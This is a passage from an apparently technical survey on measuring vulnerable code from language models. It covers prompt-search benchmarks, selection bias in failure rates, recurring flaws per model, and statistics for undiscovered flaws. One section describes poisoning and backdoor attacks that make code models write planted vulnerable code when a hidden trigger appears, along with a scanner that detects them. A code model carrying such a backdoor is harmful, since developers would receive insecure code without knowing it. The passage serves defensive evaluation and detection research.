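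Projects to make models safer also produce such prompts. *PurpCode* used DeepSeek-R1 to write 69,000 prompts from examples of vulnerable code. About 26,000 ask for new code, 21,000 give the harmless opening of a program to continue, and 21,000 ask for changes to code that is already vulnerable. The openings closely resemble CodeLMSec's.

Training on prompts like these may make a model safer in general, or it may only teach the model to recognise a familiar type of test. If the model does well on the published prompts but much worse on new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the benchmark. This check is weaker if the new prompts come from the same vulnerable examples, since they will resemble the published ones.

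A newer model may write harder prompts, so to compare scores over time, a tester needs to run some of the same models on both the old and new prompt sets. These should be open models that the tester can store, because a company can withdraw a closed one. OpenAI had already shut off access to Codex, the model behind the original Copilot, by the time the CodeLMSec paper appeared.

If each update keeps only prompts that the latest models fail, the benchmark will always show a high rate of vulnerable code, even if the models are improving. Testers could track improvement by also recording how many candidate prompts they had to try. If finding 20 failing prompts once took 50 candidates and now takes 500, the models have probably improved, provided the prompt writer has not got worse.

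### Flaws that recur within one model

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a flaw. They had six models write 1,050 programs, most of them complete web applications such as shops and blogs, and checked them with CodeQL and Semgrep. Another program linked each finding to one of 59 user-facing features, such as logging in or uploading a file. The resulting Feature-Security Table (FSTab) lists the flaws that tend to accompany each feature in a given model's code.

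The basic unit is a pair, such as "file upload, path traversal". The recurrence rate for a group of programs is

(pairs found in at least two programs) / (all pairs found in the group).

If a model's shops contain 20 different pairs and eight of them appear in more than one shop, the rate is 40%. The team calculated this for programs with the same feature, for five wordings of the same task, and for applications of the same kind. They also calculated how many of the pairs in one kind of application appeared in any other kind. The rates, in percent, are:

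| Model | Same feature | Same task, reworded | Same kind of application | Other kinds of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 23 | 34 | 42 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 35 | 21 | 32 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51 | 25 | 41 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| Composer | 44 | 36 | 46 | 57 |
| Grok | 31 | 12 | 28 | 57 |

The rates for reworded tasks are fairly low. For GPT-5.2, 77% of the pairs appeared in only one of the five versions. The paper's separate breakdown by wording gives higher averages for every model. The team did not run the same wording five times, so random variation in the models' answers could partly explain the low rates.

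In every model, more pairs reappeared in other kinds of application than within the same kind. The team calls this a "universality gap" and takes it as evidence that the flaws come from how a model writes code in general. But the comparison is uneven, because the other four kinds together contain about four times as many programs. If a pair appeared at random in 2% of all programs, it would have a 38% chance of appearing in at least one of 24 other programs of the same kind, and an 87% chance of appearing in at least one of 100 programs of other kinds. A large gap would therefore appear even if the kind of application made no difference.

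A test on new tasks gives better evidence that a model's weaknesses recur. The team built each model's table from programs for 25 tasks and used it to predict what the analysers would find in programs for 25 others. For CodeQL, the predictions included at least one actual finding in 69% of programs, compared with about 10% for random lists of the same length.

Some of this success comes from a few very common findings. The table for Claude 4.5 Opus lists a missing rate limit for 15 of the 22 features, meaning nothing stops someone from sending thousands of requests. When the team removed Semgrep's three most common rules, the predictions still succeeded for 64% of programs, compared with 18% for random lists.

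The models also share many of these tendencies. Predictions from a model's own table covered about 62% of Semgrep's findings, while predictions from another model's table covered about 46%, or about three quarters as many. This fits the transfer results, in which prompts found on one model often worked on another, but less often than on the original.

The analysers' false alarms can also recur, and they then raise the measured rates just as real flaws would. In a manual check, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine. Kordonsky and colleagues argue that the rates are conservative because the study compares models instead of counting vulnerabilities, but the comparison would still include recurring false alarms.

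### Recurring code as a sign of poisoning

A model can also repeat a flaw because someone planted it. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds insecure examples to the training data so that the model writes a particular piece of vulnerable code. In a backdoor attack, the model does so only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, which looks for such code without knowing the trigger.

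CodeScan relies on the tendency of a tampered model to finish the planted code once it has the first token. For each weakness, the scan starts with 20 harmless prompts that normally lead to secure code:

```text
for each token in a vocabulary:
    add the token to the end of all 20 prompts
    have the model continue each one
    replace names and values with placeholders
    compare the structure of the programs line by line
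    if one structure dominates:
        ask GPT-5 mini whether it contains the weakness
        if it does, report the model as poisoned
```

Comparing structure matters because a model can write the same flaw with different variable and file names. CodeScan recovered the planted code in 82 of 84 tampered models, while BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for repeated text, recovered it in only 36, even when the researchers supplied the correct first token.

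The team tested 117 models, of which 111 had about 7 billion parameters (84 tampered and 27 clean) and six were larger. The planted flaws were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections from any network. In the full test, where CodeScan had to find the first token itself, it flagged all 84 tampered models and identified the correct flaw in 81. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.4%), but with so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%.

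When the team skipped the structural comparison and had GPT-5 mini examine every batch of programs, the analysis was almost as accurate but took three times as long. Searching for recurring structures therefore mainly saves time, because it leaves the language model less code to examine.

Yan and colleagues attribute CodeScan's errors mainly to the language model's judgements. The FSTab results suggest another possible cause, since untampered models also repeat insecure code. CodeScan guards against this by starting from prompts that normally get secure answers, but the tester then needs to know what a clean model would write, which is harder for a closed model with no clean version for comparison.

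The method is also expensive to run on a paid service. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 prompts and answers of up to 60 tokens, a complete scan for one weakness could produce 38 million tokens of output. The method needs a model that continues unfinished code from an exact point, as completion tools do. A chat service may start a new answer instead of continuing from the added token.

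## What the counts and rates measure

"The model produces vulnerable code" can mean that it did so once, that a search found many separate flaws, that the model often does so on a chosen set of prompts, or that developers who use it often receive vulnerable code. Papers report all four claims in similar words, but each needs different evidence.

| Quantity | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
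| Proof that a failure exists | ChatGPT's web page function that inserts a visitor's name unchecked | The model can make this mistake |
| Number of distinct failures | The types of weakness a search has exposed | A list of flaws to fix and test again |
| Failure rate on kept prompts | 81% of ChatGPT's Python outputs on prompts kept from its own search | Comparing models or repairs on those prompts |
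| Prevalence | The share of all code written for developers that is vulnerable | Estimating everyday risk |

One vulnerable program is enough to prove that a failure exists, if the detector is right. Prevalence is much harder to measure. With u(x) again standing for the chance that a user writes prompt x, and p(x) for the failure probability, it is

prevalence = Σ u(x) · p(x),

summed over every request that developers might send. The failure rate on kept prompts is the plain average of p(x) over the K prompts that the search retained:

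kept rate = ( p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_K) ) / K.

A search that writes its own prompts can estimate p(x), but it has no information about u(x).

### How keeping failures raises the rate

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 prompts. The model fails 1% of the time on 9,000 of them and 30% of the time on the other 1,000. The tester samples one program per prompt, keeps the prompts on which the model failed, and samples one more program for each.

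| | Low-risk prompts | High-risk prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number generated | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure probability | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Expected number kept | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Expected failures on the second test | 0.9 | 90 | 90.9 |
| Failure rate on the second test | 1% | 30% | 23% |

The rate rises from 3.9% to 23%, although the model has not changed, because high-risk prompts make up about three quarters of the kept set, compared with a tenth of the original set.

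Counting the outputs that the tester used for selection would inflate the rate further. In this example, all 390 of those outputs are failures, so the rate would be 100%. The effect is smaller with more samples. If the tester took ten samples per prompt and kept every prompt with at least one failure, the failure rate would be 21% in the selection samples and 16% in fresh samples. A tester who changed the model's instructions between the two rounds of sampling could mistake that drop for an improvement.

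The results in *CodeLMSec Benchmark* allow a rough check on real data. In the larger run, ChatGPT wrote up to 750 Python prompts, and its 81% failure rate comes from new outputs for the 410 that the team kept. If the other 340 prompts never failed, the rate across all 750 would be about 44%, close to the 40% or so in the first, unfiltered search. So selection roughly doubled the rate. (Removing duplicate prompts also reduced the number kept, so the 44% is approximate.)

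The simplest fix is to also report the rate before filtering. But in the invented example, even the 3.9% rate applies only to the tester's mix of prompts. If high-risk requests made up 2% of what developers send, prevalence would be 1.6%.

### SecureForge's 23%

In SecureForge's best-known result, frontier models still produced flagged code 23% of the time when told to write secure production code and given the names of the relevant weaknesses. The evaluation used 250 held-out requests, ten for each of 25 weaknesses, and sampled ten programs per request. "Held out" means that the team did not use these requests to tune its system prompts, not that they are a random sample of what developers ask for.

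According to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, these were half of the 500 requests the team had kept because they led to insecure code. If so, every one had already failed, so the selection effect applies in full.

According to the public toolkit's documentation, its first command generates a chosen number of requests per weakness and tests each several times, but the toolkit selects the failures only later, when the walk begins. The evaluation set may instead have been built with the first command alone, in which case it would include requests that never failed. Even then, a model would have written every request from the description of a dangerous weakness. Under either account, the 23% is therefore a failure rate on chosen prompts and could be well above prevalence.

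The Stanford team tested only Python and single requests, so it calls its results a "lower bound" on the models' failure rates. Those limits could hide some failures, but the team also chose risky requests, which raises the rate, so the 23% is not a lower bound on prevalence.

SecureForge's other percentages use different denominators. Programs that both passed the functional tests and triggered Semgrep were 12.7% of all outputs. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* gives an average of 20.1%, but this is the flagged share of only the programs that passed. The three figures fit together roughly as follows, for 1,000 programs:

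| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 127 | 505 | 632 |
| Failed the functional tests | 103 | 265 | 368 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The reconstructed secure-and-correct rate is about 50% by Semgrep's rules, but the averages behind it may not cover exactly the same models.

The 23% is also an average over requests that fail at different rates. In another experiment, the team gave the model Semgrep's findings and had it retry while its code was still flagged. If every request had an independent 23% chance of failing on each attempt, fewer than one in 300 would still be flagged after three retries. But under the ordinary instructions, some were still flagged after 30. Failures must therefore be concentrated in requests that fail almost every time, and some of those failures may be false alarms that the task makes unavoidable.

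That concentration makes the average less precise. If all ten programs for a request got the same verdict, a single model's 2,500 programs would be equivalent to only 250 independent tests, and the margin of error would be about five percentage points instead of less than two.

Comparing the rates before and after tuning raises a similar problem. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* says both rates come from the 250 held-out requests. In its own caption, the Stanford team describes the first rate as the one its search elicited and the second as coming from "brand new scenarios". If only the first set of requests was selected for failures, some of the reduction would have appeared even without tuning. Running both sets of instructions on the same requests, with new outputs for each, would avoid this problem.

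### Rates from real coding sessions

To estimate prevalence, a tester needs requests from real developers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public GitHub projects. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and links it to the code they committed (saved to the project).

The SecureForge team took 203 Python tasks from an earlier release of this dataset. Most sessions involve several messages, so the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to combine the user's messages from each session into one request, without adding requirements or revealing the original agent's solution. The team then checked the resulting requests by hand. The tasks were not selected for having led to vulnerable code.

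The team ran Semgrep on the files that the original sessions had changed, before and after the changes:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that introduced at least one new finding | 22 of 203 (11%) |
| Tasks with no findings before or after | 146 of 203 (72%) |
| Findings before the changes | 177 |
| Findings removed | 21 |
| Findings introduced | 53 |
| Findings after the changes | 209 |

Users' prompts introduced at least one vulnerability in 11% of tasks (95% confidence interval about 7% to 16%). The team writes that the prompts "introduced 11% of vulnerabilities", but new findings made up 25% of all findings present afterwards.

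This rate is about half of SecureForge's 23%, as expected from the selection effect, but the samples also differ in other ways. A task in an existing project may change just a few lines, whereas each SecureForge output is a whole program. The code in the real sessions came from various agents and sometimes from the developers, and no one had added a standing instruction to write secure code.

The team also gave the 203 rewritten requests to its own set of models. Its tuned system prompts improved security and test results together on these tasks, most clearly for the strongest GPT models. This is good evidence that the tuning helps beyond the artificial requests, although the models received only a description of each task, not the project it came from.

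The prevalence of vulnerabilities can also differ between generated code and the code developers keep. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits. They ran Semgrep on the code before and after each commit and counted new findings per committed line. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, the rate was about 3.8 times as high as for code that people wrote themselves and 3.2 times as high as for code that people and agents wrote together.

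Developers may delegate different kinds of work from the kinds they do themselves, so those ratios do not show that handing a particular task to an agent would make it 3.8 times as risky. The developers were also early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. The dataset still gives a rough idea of u(x), which the searches lack. Only 12% of the prompts mainly asked for new code, the task that CodeLMSec and SecureForge test, and another 18% asked for help understanding existing code.

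### How the number of finds grows

For its larger run, CodeLMSec plotted the number of vulnerable programs against the number sampled. ChatGPT's count rose almost linearly for path traversal, cross-site scripting and out-of-bounds writes (where a C program writes past the end of its reserved memory). Extra samples added far fewer vulnerable programs for improper input validation and code injection. CodeLMSec attributes the near-linear growth to the nature of the weaknesses, since an out-of-bounds write, for example, can occur in many kinds of C program.

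A straight line is easy to misread as a steady supply of new discoveries. If a model makes one mistake in 30% of its programs, 1,000 samples will contain about 300 vulnerable programs, all with the same mistake. Suppose instead that flaw type i appears in a share qᵢ of outputs. The expected number of different types in n independent samples is

S(n) = Σ [ 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ ].

A hypothetical model has five common flaws, each in 5% of the programs it generates, and 50 rare ones, each in 0.05%. For simplicity, no program has more than one flaw.

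| Programs sampled | Expected vulnerable programs | Expected types of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 275 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 2,750 | 55 |

The number of vulnerable programs grows tenfold with each row, while the number of types grows more slowly and cannot exceed 55. A tester can therefore judge whether a search is running out of new flaws by plotting the number of types. If that curve flattens, the search has probably found most of the types its current prompts can elicit, but new prompts might elicit others.

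Near-duplicates inflate a count of programs, since renaming a variable can turn one find into two. CodeLMSec dropped programs whose text was more than 80% similar, but this can also discard real finds. The similarity score depends on how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other. The unsafe and safe versions of the command that deletes a subscriber score about 89%, so this rule would count them as duplicates. Two whole programs that differed only in that command would score even higher, and if the tester kept the safe one, the vulnerable one would be missing from the results. A better method would be to run the detector first and then group the flagged programs by the rule they triggered and the structure of the flagged code.

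### What finding nothing shows

Suppose a tester samples 300 programs and the detector flags none. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, if n independent samples contain no failures, the tester can put the rate below about 3/n with the same confidence.

The samples are independent only if the tester draws a new prompt each time. Ten programs for each of 30 prompts also make 300 samples, but they provide much less evidence about other prompts. The limit applies only to the rate at which this detector flags code. If the detector flags a third of vulnerable programs, the limit on the true rate is about 3%.

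Above all, the result holds only for the distribution of prompts that the tester sampled from. CodeGen produced no cases of code injection in its own search but 38 on ChatGPT's prompts. If all 1,250 outputs of its own search are treated as independent, which is a generous assumption, the rate there is below about 0.24%. On ChatGPT's prompts, the rate is 38 in 2,050, or 1.9%. Both rates can be correct because they describe different sets of prompts.

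### Estimating the failures that remain undiscovered

After a search has found several types of flaw, its results can also be used to estimate how likely the next sample is to reveal a new type. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses the same problem in fuzzing by adapting methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It treats each test input as an animal and each type of program behaviour as a species.

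The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate. If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n samples, the chance that the next sample will show a new type is about

U = f₁ / n.

Suppose a tester draws 500 programs, of which 450 have no flaw. The other 50 have one flaw each, of seven types:

| Type of flaw | Programs |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 24 |
| Path traversal | 14 |
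| Log injection | 7 |
| Open redirect | 2 |
| SQL injection | 1 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 1 |
| Code injection | 1 |

Three types appeared in only one program each, so the estimated chance that the next program will show a new type is 3/500, or 0.6%. Any of the 500 programs could have arrived last, and it would then have shown a new type only if no other program shared its type, which is true of three of them.

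The estimate is rough because so few types were seen only once. Another sample of 500 programs could easily contain one such type or six, giving an estimate of 0.2% or 1.2%. The estimate also tends to be slightly too high, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an alternative with less bias.

A 0.6% chance of a new type could mean that one remaining type appears in 0.6% of programs or that 60 each appear in 0.01%. A common method from ecology estimates a lower limit on the number of types still missing as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. Here that gives 9/2 = 4.5. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to test how reliable such estimates are even in fuzzing, where they have been used more.

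If the search has found no flaws, a count of flaw types gives f₁ = 0 and an estimated risk of zero, which is far too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to get an upper limit on the risk by sorting all behaviour, including harmless behaviour, into types. Any flaw would then count as a new type, so the chance of seeing a flaw cannot be greater than the chance of seeing a new type. For generated code, the tester could group safe programs by structure, but the limit would be too high to be useful if most programs had a unique structure.

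The basic estimate assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution and exactly one type per sample. A generated program can have several flaws, and Böhme provides a second model for such cases. Searches that use feedback, such as SecureForge and ASTRA, violate the first assumption because they choose each prompt based on earlier results. Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, a fuzzer that also adapts, in runs totaling 8.2 months on six programs. The bias was fairly low and shrank as the number of tests grew. But a fuzzer can run far more tests than anyone can afford to run on a closed model, so this result may not carry over. A safer approach is to set aside part of the budget for prompts drawn at random and calculate the estimate from those alone.

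The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type. Grouping flaws by CWE gives few types and probably few that appear only once, so the search looks nearly complete. Grouping them by the exact line of code makes almost every flaw unique, so the same search looks barely started.

### What a report must disclose

Two searches can be compared only if readers know how each produced its numbers:

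| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | Queries to the model under test, plus those for writing and judging | A larger budget usually finds more |
| Seeds | The examples or descriptions, and their sources | They determine which flaws the search can easily reach |
| Filters | Prompts generated, prompts kept and the rule for keeping them | Selection can multiply the failure rate |
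| Detector | Name, version and rules | A change of rules changes what counts as a failure |
| Model version | Exact version, instructions, temperature and test dates | Any of these can change p(x) |
| Removal of duplicates | The method, when it was applied, and counts before and after | It changes both the number of finds and the rate |

When searches have different budgets, a curve of distinct finds against queries is more useful than a final total because readers can compare the searches at the same number of queries. A rate on kept prompts should come from new outputs and appear beside the rate before filtering.

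Publishing all the outputs, including the unflagged ones, would let another team compare two searches using the same detector and the same definition of a duplicate. Correcting for differences in seeds or model versions would require running the searches again, which may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model.
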